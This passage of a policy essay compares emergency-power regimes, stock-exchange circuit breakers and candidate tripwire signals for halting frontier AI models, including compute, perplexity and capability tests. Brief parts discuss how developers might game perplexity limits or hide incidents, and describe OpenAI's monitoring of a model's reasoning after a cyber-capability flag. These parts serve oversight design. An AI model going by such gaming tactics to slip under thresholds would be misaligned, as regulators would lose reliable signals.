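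They also predict that politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency. An attack that killed a dozen people at a shopping mall would be far smaller than September 11, but few politicians would want to tell the families that it was not an emergency. If attacks came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. After several apparent false alarms, the public might come to see declarations as staged. A published threshold makes it easier to refuse, since an official can point to the number, but it does not remove the pressure. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's own thresholds suggests that the pressure shifts to how the tests are interpreted.

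Neither side has much evidence on whether declaring an emergency calms or frightens people, and Tribe and Gudridge admit that their own view is speculation. They object more fundamentally to setting ordinary constitutional law aside at all. They think people need to remember how their country once justified something like *Korematsu*, and that treating emergencies under a separate body of law encourages them to forget.

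Another difficulty with applying the escalator to AI is that a dangerous model does not become safer because six months have passed, whereas Ackerman assumes that the need for special powers fades as the panic subsides and the police catch up. At the 80 percent stage, 21 legislators in 100 could end the halt on a model even if nothing about it had changed. Ackerman criticised the same gap between law and reality in Poland. Rising majorities are a good way to limit broad powers over a population. For a halt on one model, it makes more sense to let the emergency order expire quickly and, if the danger persists, require the government to continue the restriction under ordinary law, with a full hearing.

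### How the US statute lost its brake

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, the president can declare a national emergency, a term the Act does not define, and must name the statutory powers to be used. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to consider whether to end it.

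The main check in the original Act was the concurrent resolution, which let a simple majority in each house end an emergency without the possibility of a presidential veto. Lawyers call this a legislative veto.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution. The Supreme Court undermined that power in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel the suspension of a deportation, and the House of Representatives had done this to Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by making law, which requires both houses to pass a bill and present it to the president. A concurrent resolution never goes to the president, so the power in the National Emergencies Act failed the same test. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution,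 which the president can veto.

A president who wants to keep an emergency will veto a resolution to end it, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Since 1985, 34 US senators have therefore been enough to preserve an emergency. Under the last step of Ackerman's proposal, which requires 80 percent approval for renewal, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber can end one.

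President Trump tested this in February 2019 by declaring an emergency at the Mexican border to build a wall for which Congress had refused most of the money. Weitzman (2021) cites a poll from the following days in which 37 percent of Americans approved and 55 percent disapproved. Both houses voted to end the emergency, including a Senate that his own party controlled. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two thirds needed to override him. Both houses voted to end it again that autumn, Trump vetoed that resolution too, and this time the Senate fell short. The emergency lasted until President Biden revoked it in January 2021. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in 2023, but Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later.

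American emergencies can therefore last for decades. President Carter declared one in November 1979 over the hostages in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency every year. Dozens of others are also in force, most of them as the legal basis for economic sanctions. Many of these sanctions have wide support, so the long durations are not all evidence of abuse. But they show that an expiry date does little to limit an emergency power when the person who holds it can renew it with a notice.

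### Canada's nine days

Canada's Emergencies Act has stricter conditions than the American statute, and its first use tested nearly all of them. Parliament passed it in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which governments had used too freely. To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to the security of Canada exists and amounts to a national emergency that existing laws cannot deal with. An early draft of the bill required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. The Federal Court later took the stricter wording as a sign that Parliament expected judges to review the decision.

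In late January 2022, people protesting against COVID-19 rules drove hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa and blocked the streets around Parliament. Other protesters blocked border crossings. The government declared an emergency on 14 February and made regulations the next day that banned certain assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) recounts that about 257 accounts were frozen and that police in Ottawa arrested 196 people. The government gave Parliament its reasons on 16 February, well before the deadline of seven sitting days. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

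The Act also requires an inquiry after every use. Justice Paul Rouleau heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers, and concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold. He reached that conclusion reluctantly and did not find the factual basis overwhelming.

The courts disagreed with him. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled in *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada* (2024) that the decision was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal powers. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling in January 2026, finding that the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security". According to the court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that existing laws were inadequate. The regulations also violated freedom of expression, because they made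 criminals of protesters who had not breached the peace. The order to the banks allowed unreasonable searches by making them hand over customers' financial information without a warrant.

Some of the evidence for this was available before the declaration. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest border crossing, on 13 February under an ordinary court injunction. The head of the national police wrote to the public safety minister's office that her force had not yet exhausted its existing tools, but she had no chance to say so when senior ministers met that day. The intelligence service never judged the protests to be a national security threat as its own statute defines one, and the Emergencies Act uses the same definition.

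The government has appealed again. *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes its submission. The government argues that the judges used hindsight to decide for themselves whether an emergency existed, when they should have asked whether ministers acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. This is close to Posner and Vermeule's position, and it has merit, since an official who expects judges to use hindsight may act too late. But the police chief's message existed before the declaration and did not reach the people deciding, so considering it is not hindsight. The standard of review is still open, because the Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

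The statute's political checks worked quickly, but the legal answer took almost four years, far too late to help anyone whose account had been frozen. There was an answer only because the Federal Court refused to drop the case when the emergency ended. The government had argued that nothing was left to decide, but Justice Mosley replied that uncertainty about when a government may use the Act would itself do harm. The American lawsuit over Fable 5, by contrast, produced no ruling.

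### What happens across countries

About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared these provisions around the world. Their *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* scores them on six elements and sorts them into six typical designs. Their *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) finds that, in natural disasters of similar severity, more people die where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. The effect is larger where an emergency is easier to declare.

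Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect this result. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. The finding is a correlation, and badly governed countries may be more likely to write generous emergency clauses. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that more executive power means better protection. The evidence is thin, and a chapter of their later book, also called *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, describes international studies as extremely scarce. Lawfare reports that executives from Ecuador to the United States increasingly use emergency measures to govern routinely, and treats the Canadian ruling as an exception.

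### Shared rules, and what remains of Schmitt's objection

People who disagree about judges and legality still agree on a good deal of the design:

- The body that uses the power should not be the only one to decide that the conditions for it exist. The Romans, Rossiter, Ferejohn and Pasquino, and Ackerman all hold this.
- The order should end soon unless someone other than its author renews it. The National Emergencies Act shows what happens when the author can renew it alone.
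- The law should name the measures and keep them narrow. Rossiter asked for this, Tribe and Gudridge missed it in Ackerman, and the Canadian regulations failed partly because they reached peaceful protesters.
- People with a motive to find fault should see the evidence, and the officials should have to account for themselves publicly afterwards. Ackerman gives this job to the opposition, Gross to the voters, and Canada to a compulsory inquiry.
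- The existing powers nearby should not offer an easier route to the same result, as South Africa's disaster statute did.

Court review does not belong on the list because Dyzenhaus wants it to be strong, while Posner and Vermeule want it to be weak. The Canadian case supports Dyzenhaus's view that review is possible, but not that it can come in time.

None of these rules overcomes Schmitt's objection that the facts of an emergency cannot be specified in advance. Some dangers can be reduced to a number, as when Germany tied pandemic restrictions to local infection rates in 2021, but a list of AI capabilities and test scores can cover only the dangers its drafters thought of. A legislature could add a reserve power for unlisted dangers, but that power would have no threshold. Whoever used it would be deciding on the exception in Schmitt's sense, and a government with a grudge against a developer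 would find it more convenient than the tripwire. The legislature can make the reserve power less attractive by making it expire sooner and requiring a second body to agree within days, but it cannot say in advance what would justify using it.

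## What the record of stock exchange trading halts shows

US stock exchanges have had a published tripwire for halting all trading, called a circuit breaker, since 1988. By 2022 it had been triggered on only five days. Regulators had also rewritten it several times by then, including once because it halted trading too readily and another time because it failed to halt trading. China adopted a similar rule in 2016 and dropped it within a week. When the price of nickel doubled in a few hours in 2022, the London Metal Exchange relied on its own judgement and had to defend its decisions in court until late 2024.

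A share price is among the easiest signals to specify in advance, so these cases show how well a tripwire works where Schmitt's objection is weakest.

### How a market-wide halt works

The present US rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), an official review by the exchanges, sets out the procedure:

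1. Before the market opens, the service that distributes share prices takes the index's closing value from the day before and calculates the values 7, 13 and 20 percent below it.
2. From 9:30 a.m. the service's software compares the index with those values every second.
3. When the index is down 7 percent, the service sends out a breach message. Each share's home exchange orders a halt in that share, and the other exchanges stop trading it too.
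4. The halt lasts 15 minutes. Traders can cancel waiting orders, and many exchanges let them queue new ones.
5. Each home exchange then holds a reopening auction, which matches the queued orders at a single price. The other exchanges resume after that.

A fall of 13 percent sets off a second halt of the same length, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. Neither can happen at or after 3:25 p.m., so that trading can finish in an orderly way at 4 p.m. Nobody has to decide whether the market is in danger before a halt begins, or show that it is safe before trading resumes.

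Staff at the Chicago futures exchange still halt trading by hand after hearing of the breach on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. These lapses were small, but they happened even though the exchanges tested the system four times a year.

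Individual shares have a separate rule called limit up-limit down. According to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each share may trade only within a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses. A fact sheet from NYSE (2015) gives the band for a typical large company as 5 percent above or below that average, widening to 10 percent near the start and end of the day. The exchanges ended some of that widening in February 2020.

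Because the band moves with the price, a sudden jump triggers it but a slow slide does not. The index rule measures the fall from a fixed point, the previous day's close, so a slow slide triggers it too.

### How the thresholds changed

Most of this history comes from *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, made the current rule permanent.

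| Approved | Reason for the change | Thresholds | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Crash of 19 October 1987 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12 and 19 percent) | One hour; two hours |
| 1996 | Faster trading technology | Unchanged | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1997 | Rising share prices had made the thresholds too sensitive | 350 and 550 points (about 5.4 and 8.5 percent) | Unchanged |
| 1998 | Halts of 27 October 1997 | 10, 20 and 30 percent | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
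| 2012 | Flash crash of 6 May 2010 | 7, 13 and 20 percent on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |
| 2022 | Four halts in March 2020 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that trading had in effect halted in places because the market could not absorb any more selling. In its report, the task force argued for planning halts in advance instead of waiting for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", on the view that trading would stop either way and a planned halt would be orderly.

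The first rule set its thresholds in Dow points. A 250-point fall was a 12 percent loss when the rule began, but share prices rose so much that by July 1996 it was only 4.5 percent. The rule had become nearly three times as sensitive with no change to its thresholds. Regulators raised them in early 1997, but prices kept climbing.

On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, at 2:36 p.m., which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had reached the 550-point threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running out before the first halt. The Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945 without a halt. Many in the industry also suspected that the two thresholds were too close together, and that traders had rushed to sell after the first halt for fear that a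 second would stop them from selling until the next day. Regulators treated the episode as a false alarm and moved to much higher thresholds, expressed as percentages.

These rules failed to halt trading on 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at one penny during the crash. The fall stopped just short of the 10 percent threshold, which in any case did not apply after 2:30. The 2012 revision lowered the thresholds, extended the hours in which they applied and shortened the halts. Exchanges also introduced the price bands for individual shares.

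The bands also had problems on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused individual securities more than a thousand times, although the S&P 500 never fell 7 percent. The company that calculates the index afterwards switched to using combined prices from all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange believes this made the index more accurate in the next crisis. Besides choosing a good signal, someone therefore had to check that it could be measured reliably during market disruption.

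### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 thresholds went unused for almost eight years. As COVID-19 spread, the index then fell 7 percent on four days within a fortnight.

| Day | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

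All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. The group's members came from the exchanges, with advisers from large investment and trading firms, so the group was partly judging its own system.

The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with. Prices became steadier afterwards, but they usually do as the morning goes on, and in some groups of shares they became less steady. The SEC added that circuit breakers are hard to study because they go off rarely and only when markets are already in turmoil.

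Other research doesn't settle whether the halts help. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after the market reopened, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, so the paper concludes that the halts were stabilising on balance. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, is more positive, but the federation is the exchanges' trade group. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction in the data and thought the market would probably have managed without the halts.

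The SEC was firmer about future testing and review. It held up the New York Stock Exchange's first proposal, which included technical tests but no continuing check on whether the design was still right. Under the final rule, large trading firms must take part in a test every year. The exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any halt, and must also review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5 percent, even if trading doesn't halt.

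### China's four days

Chinese share prices fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. The securities regulator proposed a circuit breaker in September, took public comments for two weeks, announced the rule on 4 December and put it into force on 1 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, the main index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move would close the market for the day.

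The rule triggered a halt on its first trading day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of that week's halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Monday 4 January, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7 percent, and the market closed at 1:33. On Thursday, it fell 5 percent by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day at 9:58. In *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China’s stock market today*, Quartz counted 14 minutes of trading in that session.

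By then prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The exchanges suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator said that the rule had not been the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

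Analysts blamed the thresholds for being too low and too close together, the same faults Americans had found in their own rule in 1997. A 5 percent fall was not extraordinary in a market that had just lost almost half its value. After such a fall, traders knew that another 2 percent would prevent them from selling until the next day, and the 15-minute pause gave them time to prepare to sell. The public consultation had not prevented this, but a trial might have. US regulators approved both the 1988 rule and the 2012 version as pilots.

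### The magnet effect

China's experience fits a theory from 1994, when the finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that a circuit breaker can pull prices toward its own threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. His model has two periods and traders who need to trade for reasons such as raising cash. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over both periods to avoid moving the price too much. With one, they worry as the price nears the threshold that they won't be able to trade later, so they place all their orders in the first period. This makes prices swing more and a halt more likely.

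Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result in a different way. During a halt, investors can't adjust their shareholdings in response to news. As a halt becomes more likely, fewer people want to be holding shares when it starts, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall brings the market closer to the threshold, which speeds up the process. Because this is a theoretical model, the researchers could compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker and attribute the difference to the rule. An earlier version of the same title, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), states that a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

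To test the model, they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. This gave them far more data than the few actual halts would have. As the distance shrank, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These patterns match the model but don't prove it, because markets that have fallen a long way tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

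Jian and colleagues had a sharper comparison, because China's rule appeared and vanished so quickly. They studied index futures minute by minute, covering the last ten trading days before the rule and the four days under it. They defined the distance to the threshold as

Distance = (index − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold),

which is 0 when the index has fallen 5 percent and 1 when it has risen 5 percent. They then estimated the chance of a price jump, a sudden move too large for ordinary volatility to explain, in the next minute:

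P(jump) = F(β₀ + β₁ · Distance + controls), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The controls account for recent returns, volatility and ease of trading. If the magnet effect exists, β₁ should be negative, because jumps should become more likely as the distance to the threshold shrinks. For CSI 300 futures, the estimate was a statistically significant −10.9. This implies that moving one percentage point closer to the threshold raises the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. No such relationship appeared in another period, when the index fell far enough to have triggered a halt but no halt rule existed.

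They found no magnet effect in their other tests. A price near the threshold was no more likely to fall in the next minute than to rise, and ordinary volatility did not increase significantly. The jump result is based on 10 jumps in 624 minutes, compared with 13 in 2,700 minutes before the rule, and it was unclear in one of the three futures contracts they studied. The Chinese data therefore support a magnet effect in rare, violent moves, but not a steady pull toward the threshold.

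The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, in which fear of a halt speeds up selling, at the 7 or 13 percent thresholds in the United States. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent and then recovered some of the loss. On the four days with halts, it fell past 7 percent but stopped at various points short of 13. This is weak evidence against the effect because it shows how far prices fell, not whether fear of a halt made them fall faster. Earlier studies also disagree, and most of them concern limits on single shares.

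The findings disagree partly because they concern different rules. A threshold should attract prices most when ordinary trading often comes near it and when crossing it stops people from trading for a long time. Both were true in China. In the US, the threshold was an index fall of at least 7 percent, which had happened only 16 times since 1962, and the pause lasted 15 minutes. Chen therefore recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets.

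He also advises regulators to monitor direct signs of a market breaking down, as well as the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* likewise finds, in theory, that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. Such signals may be closer to the real danger, but they make a halt somewhat less legitimate, because anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7 percent, while experts can disagree about whether a market has become disorderly.

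### Nickel and the power to decide on the day

The London Metal Exchange, the world's main market for industrial metals, had to have that argument during a crisis. Its nickel price passed $100,000 a tonne in the early hours of 8 March 2022, more than double the previous close. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reports that most of the rise took little over an hour. The exchange suspended nickel trading for eight days and cancelled every nickel trade from 8 March, worth about $12 billion.

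A halt stops future trades, but cancellation undoes trades already made. The London Metal Exchange's cancellation spared those who had bought at extreme prices and took the profits of those who had sold. Two of the losers, the hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street, claimed a combined $472 million. The High Court rejected both claims in *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (Swift and Bright, 2023). According to Insurance Journal (2023), the court held that the exchange could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances without consulting traders first.

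Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024. City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal found the law had required the exchange to have a power to cancel trades after an extreme price move. Elliott also argued that the exchange had taken its property. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the judges accepted that Elliott's contracts were property but held that its rights had always been subject to the power of cancellation. A statute also shields the exchange from most claims for damages over its regulatory work, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024).

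In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor preparation, its first fine against an exchange of this kind. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA imposes £9.2 million fine on London Metal Exchange for market disorder* (2025) notes that the sum included a 30 percent discount for settling early. *UK watchdog fines London Metal Exchange over handling of 2022 nickel crisis* (Devitt and Onstad, 2025) reports that only junior staff were on duty as the price rose sharply, and that they did not alert senior managers. If someone had stopped trading earlier that night, the exchange would have had fewer deals to cancel.

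These outcomes are consistent, because the courts asked whether the exchange had acted lawfully and the regulator asked whether it had been ready. The exchange won in court largely because its power already existed and fitted the event. The Commerce Department had no such power in June 2026, when it stretched an export rule to cover access to a model. But the traders had chosen to do business under the exchange's rules. No AI developer has agreed in that way to let a government halt its models, so a statute would have to provide the authority that the London exchange got from its contracts.

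### What carries over to AI

Circuit breakers can run without human judgement because prices are public, continuous and hard to dispute. In March 2020 nobody argued about whether the index had fallen 7 percent. AI has no signal like that. A test of a model's abilities may take weeks, its result depends on how much effort the testers put in, and the developer often runs it. Anthropic and the government could not agree on how serious the Fable bypass was even after Anthropic had tested it for two weeks. The success of automatic halts on exchanges therefore does little to support automatic halts on AI models, except where the signal is equally clear.

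Mistakes also do much less harm on an exchange. A needless circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes, while the controls on Anthropic's models lasted roughly 1,700 times as long. US regulators could therefore set thresholds by trial and error. If an AI oversight body did the same, each false alarm would impose far larger losses on developers and their customers, and failing to intervene when needed could be worse.

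A market-wide halt applies to every trader at once, so it is hard to accuse anyone of favouritism, but a halt order against one developer sends business to its rivals. Such an order is more like the nickel case, in which the exchange's decision made some traders richer and others poorer, and the losers sued. Fair procedure matters more for these orders because they do not automatically treat competitors equally.

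The most fundamental difference between a stock exchange circuit breaker and a halt to AI development is how each should end. A circuit breaker ends after a set time because its purpose is to give frightened people time to think and gather information. Time alone does not make a dangerous model safer, which is also a problem with applying Ackerman's escalator to AI. A short pause could still be useful if the oversight body needed time to check a report, but an order meant to contain a real danger needs a condition for lifting it, and stock exchange halts don't show how to write one.

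One lesson that carries over to AI is that a threshold can become too sensitive, or not sensitive enough, without anyone changing it. The 250-point fall in the Dow that triggered a halt became too sensitive a threshold as prices rose. A threshold set in computing power could become too lax as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Percentages solved the problem for share prices because they adjust automatically. Where AI has no equivalent, the rule needs a fixed date for reconsidering its numbers.

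The magnet effect depends on people being able to see a threshold coming and gain by acting before they reach it. AI developers can do this, for instance by rushing to finish a training run before a limit applies. The trading evidence is too mixed to predict how strong the effect would be, but it does suggest avoiding China's combination, in which a mild first measure served mainly as a warning that a severe one was close. The thresholds should be far enough apart that people have time to respond to the first measure before the next one takes effect.

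Preparation matters whether a halt is automatic or discretionary. The US halts worked smoothly after years of tests, while the London exchange had nobody senior watching. Even the US system let some trades through, including at one exchange that relied on a telephone call. An AI halt would have similar gaps if copies of a model ran on several cloud providers, so the oversight body should rehearse with all of them. A rule that misfires in its first week, as China's did, may be dropped before anyone can correct it.

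The SEC's reviews would also work well for AI. The exchanges concluded that their halts had calmed the market, but a regulator who read the same study did not think the evidence showed this. An oversight body that has just halted a model will be at least as inclined to believe that the halt worked, so someone else should check whether it did. Reviewing near misses, as the exchanges must after any 5 percent fall, would be even more valuable for AI, because halts of frontier models will probably be rare. Most of the evidence on whether a threshold is in the right place may come from models that came close to it without crossing it.

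## Choosing the signals that set off a tripwire

Candidate signals for a tripwire include the computing power that goes into a model, its test scores, how fast those scores rise, accidents, and forecasts of harm. No signal in AI is as quick or as easy to check as a fall in a share index.

Five criteria help in comparing signals. A signal should be tied to the danger, so that a high reading usually means a real risk. It should come early enough for an intervention to prevent the harm. Someone other than the developer should be able to measure it. It should be hard to game, meaning a developer can't easily change the reading without changing the risk. And a judge who knows nothing about machine learning should be able to understand why the reading justified the order. The bacteria count at the beach does well on all but earliness, since people may swim in dirty water for days before the next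 weekly sample.

| Signal | Tied to the danger | Early | Measurable by outsiders | Hard to game | Explicable to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, before training starts | Yes, with access to data centres | Fairly | Yes |
| Perplexity | Loosely | Yes, before later training | Only with access to the raw model | No | With effort |
| Capability tests | Closely, if the test is hard enough | Before release | Yes, with access to the model | Partly | Yes, if the task is plain |
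| Time horizon | Loosely | Before release, if testers get access | Yes | Partly | Yes, but the error range is wide |
| Speed of growth | Loosely | Partly | Only if developers share data | Partly | With difficulty |
| Incidents | Closely | No | Yes, if the effects reach them | Partly, since developers can hide them | Yes |
| Forecast harm | It is an estimate of the danger | Yes | Anyone can forecast, but nobody can check in time | No | Poorly |

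### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours it as the main trigger for a worldwide pause. The measure is objective, the EU's AI Act already uses it, and a regulator can act on it before the model exists. The paper rejects tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because they miss dangers nobody has thought of. Regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a first ceiling.

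They concede that compute is an indirect measure of risk, and one that becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If a threshold T₀ is right today and the need falls r-fold a year, the threshold that catches equally capable models after t years is

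T(t) = T₀ / rᵗ.

After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ on the slowest estimate and 2.8 × 10²¹ on the fastest. No legislature can schedule reductions in advance across a range that wide, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change the figure quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. Barnett describes two other weaknesses of compute thresholds. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, and a finished model can become more capable by running longer on each problem.

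Compute is still the best signal for deciding which training runs an oversight body should examine before they start. But compute alone is a weak ground for a halt order, because a judge would ask what the danger was, and the body couldn't answer that with a compute figure.

### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly they predict:

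L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), and perplexity = e^L,

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 0.69 the model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but admits not knowing what they will be. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone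 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared standards in an essay on 30 November, but they did not name an outside verifier.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but called loss a flawed basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Developers can also game it, and a cap on pretraining alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. By Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

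Kaplan works for a competitor, but independent evidence supports the first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group. A perplexity cap would therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent of the present speed. The result may not transfer to closed models, and developers under a cap would put more effort into the other stages.

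An outside tester could make losses more comparable between companies by running every model on the same fresh text and adjusting for token length, much as Ivanov did. Each company now measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any limit.

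It is harder to stop developers from gaming perplexity. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. A developer who wanted to stay within a limit could find subtler ways to worsen its model's score. Perplexity is therefore more useful for tracking a trend, as OpenAI has done privately since at least 2019, than for triggering a halt order.

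### Tests of dangerous abilities

Capability tests measure the danger most directly, because the tester gives the model a task an attacker would need to do and sees whether it succeeds. But it is hard to define what counts as success. Karnofsky quotes company policies from late 2023 to mid-2024 that use the phrases "meaningfully improved assistance" and "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and a court could not say where either begins.

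Karnofsky's remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Tests that are easier to run can cover skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. By February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy, its biology tests had left it unsure whether its models had the dangerous ability.

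OpenAI faced the same uncertainty over cyberattacks and treated it as the signal. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026), a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets.

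OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, kept testing the model, and introduced universal monitoring and tighter test environments, as Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. On 18 August it described further safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, including better security for its research environments and more monitoring of the model's written reasoning. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

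If OpenAI had waited for positive evidence, it would have acted 25 days later. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response.

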